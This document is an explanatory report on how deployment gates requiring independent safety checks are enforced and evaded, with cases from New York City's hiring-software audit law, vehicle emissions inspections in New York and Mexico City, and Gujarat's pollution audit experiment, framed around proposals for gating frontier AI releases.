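# How deployment gates that require independent safety evaluation are enforced and evaded

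## What a deployment gate is and where it can fail

A deployment gate is a rule that nobody may sell, release or use a product until someone has completed a required check on it. In the United States, new drugs, medical devices, aircraft designs, restaurants and house extensions all go through gates. Lawyers treat many of these rules as permits. *The Permit Power Revisited* (Biber and Ruhl, 2016) defines a permit as an agency's discretionary permission, which courts can review, to do what a statute would otherwise prohibit. American local, state and federal agencies issue millions of permits, according to *The Role of Permits in the Regulatory State* in The Regulatory Review.

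The main alternative to a gate is to let firms release products freely and make them pay for any harm that follows. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, named four considerations that bear on the choice: whether the authorities or the firm knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm in full, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. A gate looks better when one failure could bankrupt the firm responsible, or when victims could not trace an injury to its cause.

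In 1937 the firm S.E. Massengill sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for strep throat. Its control laboratory had checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody had checked whether it was poisonous. It contained diethylene glycol, an antifreeze compound, and killed more than 100 people. Congress responded in 1938 with a deployment gate, a statute that required firms to submit evidence of a new drug's safety before selling it. *Certified Safe* (2024) recounts this history in arguing for a similar gate on AI.

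The AI proposals concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level of their time. Many of their developers publish a safety framework, which sets rules for how they test their models and what they must do in response to the results. They often publish a system card with a new model, reporting its tests, risks and safeguards. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes how "release gate regulation" could grow out of these practices. Companies would first share their own test results, independent bodies would later run tests too, and eventually a regulator would decide whether a high-risk model can be released.

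The cases that follow are New York City's audit rule for hiring software, vehicle inspection and pollution audits, Volkswagen and Boeing, European product certification, and then the rules that governments and developers in several countries have put on AI models. The report includes the older industries because their gates have been in place for decades, long enough for failures to occur.

### What counts as a gate

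An independent evaluator is a person or body that tests a product but neither developed it nor depends on the developer for a favourable result. In a self-assessment, the product's developer or user carries out the required check. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points to the poor record of companies "grading their own homework" in other industries, and to the pressure that launch dates put on safety teams. It also concedes that outsiders often lack the access to judge the risk at all. An independent check by someone who sees only the public product can therefore be worth less than an honest check by an insider, but nobody outside can tell which insiders are honest. Some AI developers do not even include outside checks in their written plans. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one framework 0% for third-party replication of its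 safeguard tests because the framework did not mention any.

A deployment gate requires a check before a product has customers, whereas periodic audits happen on a schedule, after customers have started using the product and would lose something if it were withdrawn. But a single check before release does not cover later changes. This is a serious gap for AI, because Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. American drug and aircraft regulators check products before approving them and continue to monitor them afterward.

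A gate also needs a gatekeeper, a person or body with the power to refuse entry or release based on the check. A duty to disclose doesn't create one. A firm that only has to disclose can publish an alarming test result and release the product the same day, and any consequences have to come from customers, journalists or courts.

Biber and Ruhl place permits on a spectrum, from activities that are lawful until an agency withdraws permission to activities that are unlawful until an agency grants it. Somewhere in the middle is the notice of intent, where a firm tells the agency what it plans and may go ahead unless the agency moves to stop it. A rule's label does not reliably show where it falls on that spectrum. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), for instance, combines approval, licensing and filing requirements in one indicator, though a filing requirement is a gate only if the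 office that receives the filing can hold the product back.

### Six steps

First, someone has to recognise that the gate covers the product. Coverage means which products, firms and uses a gate applies to, and who decides that. A homeowner who describes a new extension as a garden shed may never meet a building inspector. Exemptions are a particular weakness because, as Biber and Ruhl observe, an agency can tighten a general permit but cannot pull an exempt project back into the programme when it turns out to be risky. For AI models, the boundary between building and deploying is awkward. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) notes that developers use models internally and try them out on paid testers well before wide release, so a licence that covers only wide release comes after these uses have begun.

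The second step requires an evaluator who is competent and free to report bad results. Massengill's laboratory may have been candid about flavour, but it did not test for toxicity. Even a competent evaluator may have reason to hold back. A home inspector who gets most of her work from one estate agent knows that reporting many defects could lose her bookings. To protect independence, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, work on standard terms so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor, and observe a cooling-off period when they move between auditing and industry.

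Third, the evaluator has to test the same product that the firm deploys. If a restaurant scrubs its kitchen the night before an announced inspection, the result doesn't show how clean the kitchen usually is. Physical products tend to stay the same after a test, but a software firm can change its product overnight without any change being visible from outside.

The fourth step is refusal. A gatekeeper needs the legal power to block deployment, unlike a fire officer who may write to a nightclub about its blocked exit but cannot close the place. It also needs to have decided what counts as failure, or it will find it hard to fail anyone. Such criteria are poorly developed for AI. Developers have begun to write safety cases, which are documented arguments that a model is safe enough to deploy, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds the guidance on how risk analyses should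 inform them underdeveloped. Under the scheme in *Certified Safe*, the regulator sets the requirements while the model is still in training, before anyone has final results to argue over.

A gate can also fail because a firm deploys without applying for approval. Such a firm faces no penalty unless someone detects it, and the gatekeeper's own files are little help because they cover only applicants. Detection usually requires a source outside the application process, such as a complaint, an informant, or a trace of the activity itself. *Certified Safe* therefore calls for stronger protection for whistleblowers and better tracking of the computing power used in large training runs.

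Last, detection has to bring a penalty that matters. Courier firms in big cities budget for parking tickets.

### When skipping pays

The fifth and sixth steps work together, and a simple inequality describes how. Skipping the check pays when

B > p × F

where B is the gain from skipping (the test cost saved plus the value of an earlier launch), p is the chance of detection and F is the penalty. Gary Becker put the economics of enforcement into formal terms in *Crime and Punishment* in 1968, and Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, give the condition in nearly this form, noting that the gain can simply be the money a firm saves by not taking a precaution.

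In a hypothetical case, a firm faces a test that costs $200,000 and takes three months, and launching three months earlier is worth $1.8 million. The firm's gain from skipping the test, B, is therefore $2 million. The regulator catches one in ten firms that skip the test and fines each one $5 million. The expected penalty is 0.1 × $5 million, or $500,000, so the firm comes out $1.5 million ahead by skipping. To make skipping unprofitable, the regulator must raise the fine above $20 million, raise the chance of detection above 40%, or combine smaller increases in both.

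Raising the fine is cheap because it requires no extra inspectors, but a firm can't pay more than it has. If the firm in the example has only $12 million, no fine will deter it at a 10% chance of detection, because the most it can expect to lose is $1.2 million. To deter it, the regulator would have to catch about 17% of firms that skip the test and take everything from each. Very heavy fines can also remove the incentive to avoid a worse violation. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, gives the example of a thief who will lose his hand for stealing five dollars and so might as well steal five thousand. Similarly, if a gate punishes a late form as harshly as a missing test, a firm that has already missed the filing deadline has no reason to run the test.

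Polinsky and Shavell conclude that the fine should equal h/p, the harm divided by the chance of detection. If an unchecked launch in the example does $3 million of harm on average, the fine should be $30 million, and the firm complies. If the average harm is only $1 million, the fine should be $10 million, and the firm skips the evaluation. On this theory, that is the correct outcome because the firm's gain exceeds the harm. Stigler doubted that society credits offenders with their gains at all, and for theft or assault he seems plainly right. It is less clear that he is right for a deployment gate, because part of the value of an early launch goes to the people who get to use the product sooner.

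The inequality assumes that firms know p and F, that they care only about expected money, and that B is the same for every firm that skips the test. The last assumption is the most misleading, because the firms the gate exists to stop have the most to gain from skipping. A firm with a sound product gains only a launch a few months earlier, while a firm whose product would fail the test can launch only by skipping it, so B is the whole profit.

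### How losses compound

Small failure rates at several steps combine into a large one. Suppose that each of three steps works for 80% of the products that reach it: officials recognise the product as covered, a competent and independent evaluator tests it, and the firm deploys what the evaluator tested. Only about 51% of products are then properly checked (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512). If the gatekeeper acts on 80% of bad results, the gate stops about 41% of dangerous products, even if the test never misses one. To have 90% of products properly checked, each step would need a success rate of nearly 97%.

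A well-known model of government programmes by Pressman and Wildavsky multiplied probabilities in this way, which made it seem a paradox that any programme succeeds. Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, re-examined the model and concluded that its result depended on its assumptions and that its probabilities had no empirical basis. The 80% here has no empirical basis either. The 51% follows if the 80% is a share of the products that reached each step. If each rate was measured separately across all products, the result depends on how much the failures overlap. Then 80% of products are properly checked if the failures affect the same fifth at every step, but only 40% if they affect a different fifth each time.

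### Compliance, harm and the opposite error

A gate can have a high compliance rate and still prevent no harm. If 950 of 1,000 products go through the check, compliance is 95% (these figures are again invented). But if 20 of the products are dangerous and all 20 are among the 50 that skipped the check, the gate has prevented no harm. By the argument about B, this is more likely than it would be by chance. A gate can also fail when every product goes through the check, if the check tests for the wrong thing.

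Agencies tend to report what they can count. Stigler cites the US Federal Trade Commission, which for 1966 reported inspecting 12,625 plants and settling 213 cases over fur and textile labels. In his view, the commission had no criterion for judging how much enforcement was enough. The number of refusals is not a much better measure of whether a gate works, because a gate that never refuses anyone may be useless, or it may be so credible that firms fix their products before they apply.

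A gate can also fail in the opposite way, by delaying or blocking a safe product. Suppose all 1,000 products come to the gate, and the test fails 90% of the 20 dangerous ones and 5% of the 980 safe ones. It stops 18 dangerous products and 49 safe ones, so nearly three in four refusals are mistakes. Whether that is acceptable depends on the products. Few would object if the 18 would have poisoned people and the 49 were new flavours of cough syrup. But if the 49 are medicines with no substitute, people may die waiting for them, and those deaths will be harder to trace to the gate than the 1937 deaths were to trace to Massengill.

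A regulator's deadline partly determines which error is more common. The 1938 drug law gave the Food and Drug Administration 60 days to deny an application, which favoured the applicant when officials were slow, and Congress extended the period to 180 days in 1962. Permits also burden some firms more than others. Biber and Ruhl describe them as barriers to entry, because much of their cost is fixed and so weighs most on small firms, and because an incumbent that has been through the process once finds the next permit easier. *Certified Safe* favours a gate for AI but lists regulatory overhead among the five main obstacles to one.

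Wrongful refusals and delays also weaken enforcement. Stigler points out that convicting innocent people encourages crime because it narrows the difference between offending and not offending. A test that fails safe products at random similarly weakens a firm's incentive to make its product safe. Delay raises B. In the worked example, a fine of $25 million deterred the firm from skipping a three-month test. If the test takes six months and each month of delay costs the firm as much as before, B rises to $3.8 million while the expected penalty stays at $2.5 million, so skipping the test becomes profitable again.

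## New York City's audit rule for hiring software

Many employers use software to score or rank job applications before a person reads them. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), enforced since July 2023, sets a deployment gate for some of this software. An employer or employment agency may not use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for a job or promotion in the city unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year and it has posted a summary of the results on its website. It must also give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice before using the tool. New York City was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

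New York City's rule gives no one the power to block a hiring tool. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, says in its guide *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) that the law does not require employers to take any specific action on an audit's results, though ordinary anti-discrimination laws still apply. The city can penalize only the use of a tool without an audit, a published summary or the required notices. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and every day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, though they found it unclear whether violations also multiply by tool, applicant or job posting.

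### Which tools count

Under the city council's definition, a covered tool must use machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or artificial intelligence to produce a simplified output, such as a score, classification or recommendation. The employer must also use that output "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Whether a tool is covered depends almost entirely on the phrase "substantially assist", because few if any products make hiring decisions with no human involved.

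Under the rules the department finalised in April 2023, software substantially assists a decision only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other factors, including human judgement.

If an employer gives a software score 34% of the weight in choosing whom to hire, and an interview and a work sample 33% each, the law covers the tool. If the employer moves one percentage point from the software to the interview, the tool is no longer covered, although the software is the same and the ranking of candidates will hardly change. Only the employer knows the weights it uses, and the law has no procedure for challenging an employer's decision that it is exempt. As Wright and colleagues point out, two employers can therefore use identical software and have different duties.

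Critics predicted this in public comments on the last draft of the rules. *Auditing Work* (2024), by Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, reviews the 46 comments. Software vendors and hiring platforms thought the law too broad. Civil society groups, which included some of the paper's authors, warned that employers would use the "substantially assist" test to declare themselves exempt. They repeatedly asked the department to drop the test, but the department kept it.

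The law also makes the employer alone responsible for getting an audit, because a city has little power over a software company based elsewhere. But most employers lease their tools and may be unable to inspect how the software works.

### The impact ratio

The central number in a bias audit is the impact ratio. For a tool that advances some applicants and rejects others, the auditor first works out each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants who advance. Then

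impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

In the example the department published with its rules, 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%) advance. The impact ratio for women is 0.47 ÷ 0.48, or about 0.98. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations of race, ethnicity and sex.

American regulators have a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, under which a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of discriminatory impact. The New York law sets no minimum ratio. One group in the department's example falls below 0.8. Of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, 7 advance, against 52% of white men, which gives a ratio of 0.79. If one more of the 17 had advanced, the ratio would have been 0.90. Ratios for groups this small are mostly noise, and the rules let an auditor leave out any group that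 makes up less than 2% of the data, so the smallest groups often get no published result. In the audits that Wright and colleagues collected, 20% of the impact ratios were missing for this reason.

For a tool that gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This comparison can miss disparities in who gets interviewed. If two groups of 100 applicants each have 50 people above the median, the impact ratio is 1.0, which means the rates are equal. The ratio is still 1.0 if the employer interviews only the ten highest scorers and all ten come from the first group.

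### How many employers posted audits

Wright and colleagues made the first systematic search for audits, a few months after enforcement began. They started with employers that had recently hired Cornell University graduates, added the country's 100 top-ranked internship providers and firms found in a pilot search, and removed those with no plausible link to the city. They drew 391 at random from the remaining 511. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched these employers' websites and their pages on two job sites, as a keen applicant might, for up to 30 minutes per employer.

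| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in the city | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without open jobs in the city | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had posted both an audit and a notice. The audit figure may well be too high for employers of this kind, because the pool included firms found in a pilot search for audits. The notice figure is probably too low, because the students did not submit applications and so could not see notices that arrive only after someone applies.

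Only some of the 373 employers for which the students found no audit are breaking the law, and an outsider can't tell which. Wright and colleagues call this condition "null compliance". Some of the employers may use no such software, or use it in a way that the rules exempt. Others may never have heard of the law, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have paid for an audit and decided to keep it private. A few may have posted an audit that the students didn't find. A researcher can count the employers that comply but can't calculate a compliance rate without knowing how many are required to.

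Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation that worked with the researchers, then emailed the employers to ask. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Two sent an audit, and one said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York to comply with the law.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) assembled a larger collection in *Auditing the Audits*. They searched for more than a year and found 116 audits in 44 reports, published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. They compared this with an industry estimate that more than 98% of those companies use applicant tracking software, but the comparison is loose because such software often only stores and routes applications.

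### What the published audits were worth

Employers had a reason to hide bad results. A federal regulator or a rejected applicant's lawyer could use an audit with a low ratio as evidence, and Wright and colleagues suggest that counsel may advise a client to risk the city's fine rather than publish one. They argue that a discrimination case could cost far more than the fine, but the federal settlement they cite, over software that rejected older applicants, was for $365,000, less than the city's theoretical maximum. The advice still makes sense under the deterrence inequality if the chance of a city fine is close to zero.

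There is some direct evidence that employers hide audits. Several auditors told Groves and colleagues that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues found that one employer had taken down an audit with two ratios below 0.8, though it may have stopped using the tool. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the audits they collected were below 0.8, while auditors believed that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail that test.

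In the later collection, however, Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. The two figures can both be right, because a single audit may contain dozens of ratios (the department's example has 23) and one low ratio puts the whole audit in the 53%. Still, employers are not suppressing every unwelcome number, since more than half of these published audits contain one.

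A bigger problem is that many of the ratios may be wrong. In 83% of the audits, the auditor left out applicants who had not given their race or sex. Suppose that 45 of a group's 100 known applicants advance, and that 50% of the most selected group do. The published ratio is 0.90. Now suppose that another 50 applicants, whose race is unknown, all belong to the first group. If none of them advanced, the group's selection rate is 45/150 and the ratio falls to 0.60. If all 50 advanced, the rate is 95/150 and the ratio rises to 1.27. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such bounds for the audits that disclosed the number of missing applicants, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They concede that this worst case is unlikely. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same demographic mix as the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

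Some audits hardly tested the tool. The rules permit "test data" when an employer has too few real applicants, and the department set no requirements for that data. One auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function. An employer using a tool for the first time may also rely on an audit based on data from other employers' applicants, even if those employers hired for different jobs or used a different cut-off score.

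Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 people, most of them auditors, who described how much depended on the auditor's honesty. Vendors resisted handing over data, and non-disclosure agreements made audits harder. One auditor said that the guidance on choosing data was so loose that "we could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", but said they would not do it. Some auditors guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, which the rules forbid. One client with no data on sex had assumed an even split because the national population is roughly half male. Some employers had used another department of their own company as the independent auditor, although the rules exclude anyone who works for the employer. The city department that enforces the rule does not approve auditors or keep a list of them.

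### The state's audit of the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller judged the enforcement "ineffective", according to *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a client briefing by the law firm DLA Piper.

The department relied mainly on complaints. The Comptroller's staff tested this by calling 311, the city's general helpline, with complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt of DCI Consulting Group, which sells these audits, reports that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. A weaker source, the vendor blog post *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in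 2026*, says there were 12 test calls, so three got through, and that the department received two real complaints in two years.

Better call routing would not have produced many more complaints. In its guide, the department asks people who complain for the tool's name and type, along with any notice they received. Applicants who were given no notice will rarely know that the employer used a tool, let alone what it was called, so the employers that ignore the law most completely are the least likely to attract a complaint.

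The department had also reviewed 32 companies on its own initiative and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and public posting. Some of these findings might not survive a challenge, because they are not rulings. But the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, so its figure is harder to defend. The review was also poorly suited to finding evasion, because the 32 companies came from lists, compiled at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, of employers that had published audits. It therefore missed every employer that had posted nothing.

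Commissioner Mayuga had already told the city council much of this. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025) said that her department had no expertise in artificial intelligence or discrimination, had received no new resources for the law, and took an "education-first approach". She also said it had not received a significant number of complaints.

In its reply to the Comptroller, the department said that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, staff training, better tracking, checks on whether employers renew their audits each year, help from the technology office, and interviews and demonstrations of tools where appropriate. It declined to research why there were so few complaints,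 to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate fully the potential violations the Comptroller had found. The law allows the city's lawyers to go to court over any violation, whether or not anyone has complained.

DLA Piper warned employers in January 2026 to expect more investigations and higher penalties. In August, Washington Legal Foundation (2026) still presented the audit to employers as a sign of where regulation was heading. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect employees, which may produce better information but carries no penalties. There is little evidence of actual penalties. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they wrote in 2025. Timko and Schmidt, summarizing the Comptroller's findings, describe enforcement actions as rare and without follow-up. Neither they nor DLA Piper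 mentions a fine, though the city may have issued one.

### Narrow coverage or evasion

The department's view that violations are not widespread could be correct. Few employers post audits, possibly because few use covered tools. The rules exclude software that searches résumé banks or invites people to apply, as well as formulas whose inputs and weights a person has set by hand. An employer can also legitimately use a covered product in an exempt way, for instance by treating its score as one minor factor among several. Nearly all of the employers that answered the 2023 survey said they were exempt.

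That last piece of evidence is weak, since an employer that was evading the law would give the same answer. Some employers also seem to have misread the test. Wright and colleagues found statements on careers pages that the company did not rely *solely* on automated tools, which is not enough for an exemption. A recruiter who reads only the top 50 of 2,000 ranked applications may sincerely believe that people make the decisions, but the ranking was arguably the only factor for the other 1,950 applicants.

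A fairer test would look at employers that had already accepted they were covered. An employer that posted an audit in 2023 and kept using the tool needed a new one within a year. Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 successor for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023. Some of the other 12 have innocent explanations. An audit from December 2023 was not yet due for renewal when the search ended in early November 2024, some reports came from vendors, which have no duty to post, and some employers may have dropped the tool. But narrow coverage can't easily explain why an employer that was covered one year posted no audit the next, unless it changed how it used the software. It also can't explain why clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool kept it private, if they went on using the tool.

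So narrow coverage probably explains much of the silence, though some employers are almost certainly evading the rule. Nobody can measure either, because an employer that decides it is exempt does not have to record or report that decision. Outsiders also cannot tell legal avoidance from evasion. An employer that really gives its software less weight to escape the audit has obeyed the law, and may have reduced the effect of any bias in the software, but one that changes the weights only on paper has broken the law.

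Wright and colleagues propose closing this loophole by applying the law to any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer claims to use it. An inspector could then tell whether the law applies by examining the software. But an employer whose recruiters glance at a ranking and ignore it would also have to pay for an audit every year.

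## Testers paid by those they test, in vehicle inspection and Gujarat's pollution audits

Even if New York City's hiring rule covered every employer, each employer would still choose and pay its own auditor. That gives the auditor the same reason to be lenient as a home inspector who relies on one estate agent for business. Lenient testing can spread without bribery, because if clients leave strict testers, lenient ones end up with most of the business. Financial auditors, notified bodies (the private organisations that certify products for sale in Europe) and some evaluators of AI models are also chosen and paid by the companies they assess. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a remedy in India in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. At the time, they knew of no third-party audit market in which the audited party did not hire the auditor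 directly.

Vehicle emissions testing has the same conflict of interest, and it is a true deployment gate because an owner whose car fails generally cannot register it or legally keep driving it until it passes. Most American states that require the test have private garages perform it, and the driver picks the garage. Each test leaves a computer record, so economists have been able to search millions of results for signs of cheating.

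### Inspection stations in New York State

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million tests from 11,423 stations in New York State between 2007 and 2010. The state fixes the price of a test, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so stations can't compete on price but can attract customers by making cars more likely to pass. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the next year, and a returning customer is worth far more than the test fee. For example, servicing and repairing a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee cost more than $2,200 a year, and garages typically keep about half of such bills as gross profit.

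A garage can also profit by failing a car and selling the repair. Bennett and colleagues thought this incentive was much weaker, because the owner can get a second opinion at another station. The state also exempts a car for a year if it still fails after $450 of repairs.

The tests in the study relied on the car's computer, which stores a code when it detects a fault in the emissions system. A mechanic can erase the codes just before the test. Erasing them also clears several "readiness" indicators, which are set again only after substantial driving, and a car with too many unset indicators fails. New York allowed two unset indicators on cars from model years 1996 to 2000 but only one on later cars, so erasing the codes worked better on the older cars.

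Because no record directly shows a mechanic erasing a code to cheat, Bennett and colleagues looked for passes that the condition of the car could not explain. They counted each station's rivals within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks, and compared pass rates for cars of the same make, model, age and mileage in the same area. If stations tested honestly, the number of nearby rivals should not affect whether a car passes. But each additional rival raised the pass rate by 0.07 percentage points in the raw data and by about 0.09 points after these adjustments. Since only 7% of cars failed, an extra rival meant that about one in every 100 cars that should have failed passed instead.

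Stations in crowded areas might have had higher pass rates for another reason, such as learning tricks from their neighbours. To check, the researchers looked at 442 stations that have no customers to lose because they test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of a police department or an electricity company. These stations did not become more lenient when they had neighbours. Competition affected ordinary stations more when they tested older cars, whose results were easier to manipulate, and when they were newly opened and had few regular customers. It had almost no effect for luxury cars, whose owners seldom switch garages. Fear of losing customers fits all of these results, and it is hard to think of another explanation that does.

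Even a garage with no competitor nearby wants its customers to come back, so the effect of one more rival does not measure how much cheating there is. Bennett and colleagues cite estimates that between 20% and 50% of cars that should fail pass fraudulently. The estimates come from California, Mexico and New York, and all are for an older test that samples exhaust at the tailpipe. In one of the studies behind that range, Pierce and Snyder, two of Bennett's co-authors, found that when the state tightened its limits, over half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately, an improvement that legitimate repairs could not explain.

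Little of this seems to involve bribery. Inspectors earn an hourly wage, and undercover operations have rarely found them taking bribes. Leniency looks more like a business policy, since inspectors who change jobs adopt the pass rate of their new station. In 2010 the state carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits of stations. Acting on these and on complaints, it revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. But a single car with erased codes proves little, because a flat battery erases them too.

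### Donor cars in Mexico City

Oliva (2015), in *Environmental Regulations and Corruption*, estimated that 9.6% of car owners in Mexico City paid bribes of about $20 to get around the emissions test. The official fee in 2003, the year she studied, was $16, and every second attempt was free. An owner without a valid certificate risked a fine of $79 to $325.

The testing machine sent its readings straight to a computer, so a technician could not type in a false number, but he did type in the car's details. For a bribe, he could enter a dirty car's details while the previous customer's clean car was still connected. The clean "donor" car then supplied the readings for two or more certificates in a row.

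Two readings from one car resemble each other more than readings from two different cars do. Oliva therefore took the 2003 records, which covered 1.6 million vehicles, and estimated an equation of this form for each testing centre:

reading = γ × previous reading in the same lane + effect of the car's own characteristics + error

In an honest centre, γ should be about zero, because one car's pollution should not predict the next car's once the equation accounts for age, make, engine size and mileage. A positive γ suggests donor cars. Because γ could also be positive if similar cars arrived together, perhaps from the same company, she adjusted for readings taken at about the same time in neighbouring lanes.

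In a 2012 version of the paper, Oliva found signs of donor cars at 63 of the city's 80 centres, using a threshold at which chance alone would flag about four. A different test, which compared the order of readings with random reshufflings, flagged 75. In 2002, newspaper reporters had taken a dirty car to seven randomly chosen centres and got a certificate from six by paying a "tip".

This method identifies only centres, so Oliva had to estimate separately how many drivers cheated. She used the centres with the least sign of donor cars to work out how often a car of a given type would pass honestly, then compared this with the passes and retests in the rest of the fleet. The 2012 version estimates that 9.6% of owners of older cars cheated. This is probably too low, because owners of the dirtiest cars may avoid honest centres. The cars tested there would then be cleaner than average, making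 the estimate of honest passes too high.

The centres already had safeguards, including approved equipment, cameras with publicly available video, and unannounced government inspections. The inspectors checked the equipment and it worked, but testers were using it on a car other than the one they were certifying.

Stopping the fraud might not have been worth the cost. In Oliva's 2012 simulation, ending the cheating and making retests more expensive would have cut emissions by 1,443 tons and prevented deaths valued at about $1.5 million, but it would have cost car owners about $3.7 million. Counting illness as well as deaths would raise the benefit.

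### Gujarat's audits before the reform

The vehicle studies had to infer cheating from patterns because nobody had retested the same cars. In the Indian state of Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues compared auditors' readings with repeat measurements at the same factories and changed how the auditors were hired and paid.

In 1996 the Gujarat High Court ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired an auditor, who was supposed to visit in three seasons, take air and water samples, and report to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The audits covered factories already in operation, so they were not a deployment gate, but the board could close a factory or cut off its electricity if its report was missing or bad.

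On paper, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. But factories reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480 at the time) for an audit, while Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. At those prices, many auditors can't have been taking all the samples.

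The board thought the reports were too inaccurate to use and did little more than formally review them. Manufacturers then asked the court to scrap the audits, arguing that the board did nothing with them. They lost in 2010, and the court instructed that the data should not "collect dust in the archives of the office" (Harvard Kennedy School teaching case, 2016).

### The experiment

The researchers worked with the board on an experiment covering the audits for 2009 and 2010. It included all 473 factories they identified as subject to these audits around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly assigned 233 factories to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

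Under the new system, the researchers randomly assigned each factory an auditor it had to use. They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, which covered the average cost and left a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks.

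In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy, measured by how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average stayed at 45,000. Late that year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of factories under the old system, whose auditors had not been warned.

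The difference is clearest for particulates, the fine solids in smoke from a factory's boiler. The table gives the share of readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, where an auditor might put an invented number to make the factory look compliant without attracting attention.

| | Auditors' readings | Colleges' repeat readings |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

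The auditors' readings bunched just below the limit but the colleges' did not, so the bunching can't be explained by factories spending just enough on filters to comply. Under the old system, the colleges found 59% of particulate readings above the limit, while auditors reported 7%. The colleges also found more very low readings than the auditors did. Auditors apparently wrote down a number just under the limit even for some clean factories, because that was cheaper than measuring.

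Across all the pollutants, 56% of the colleges' readings under the old system were within the limit. Auditors reported that about 85% were, so roughly 29% of their readings were false passes. The new system cut these false passes by about 80%, but some remained, as the 39% in the table suggests.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, 15 of them in the second year. These firms reported more violations at the factories assigned to them than at the factories that had hired them, so the new system did not get its results simply by attracting more honest auditors. The difference within firms is less certain when the researchers compare audits with repeat readings, because they had far fewer of those (p = 0.12).

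### What happened to pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at factories in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. The fall was in water pollution; the change in air pollution was small enough to be chance. A few extremely dirty factories under the old system widened the gap, and capping the most extreme readings reduced it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a later case study by J-PAL, the economists' research network, credits the reform with a 28% cut in air and water pollutants, which sounds more definite than the underlying estimates.

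The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. The dirtiest factories made most of the cuts in pollution, and many remained over the limit. This fits how the board enforced the limits. It sent a closure warning or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was less than one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit. A factory slightly over the limit therefore had little reason to change, even when its readings were reported honestly.

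The new system also did nothing about missing audits. Between 26% and 36% of the factories in each group filed no report in a given year, usually claiming to be exempt, as the employers did in New York. Duflo and colleagues saw signs that, under the old system, the factories that filed no report included especially dirty ones.

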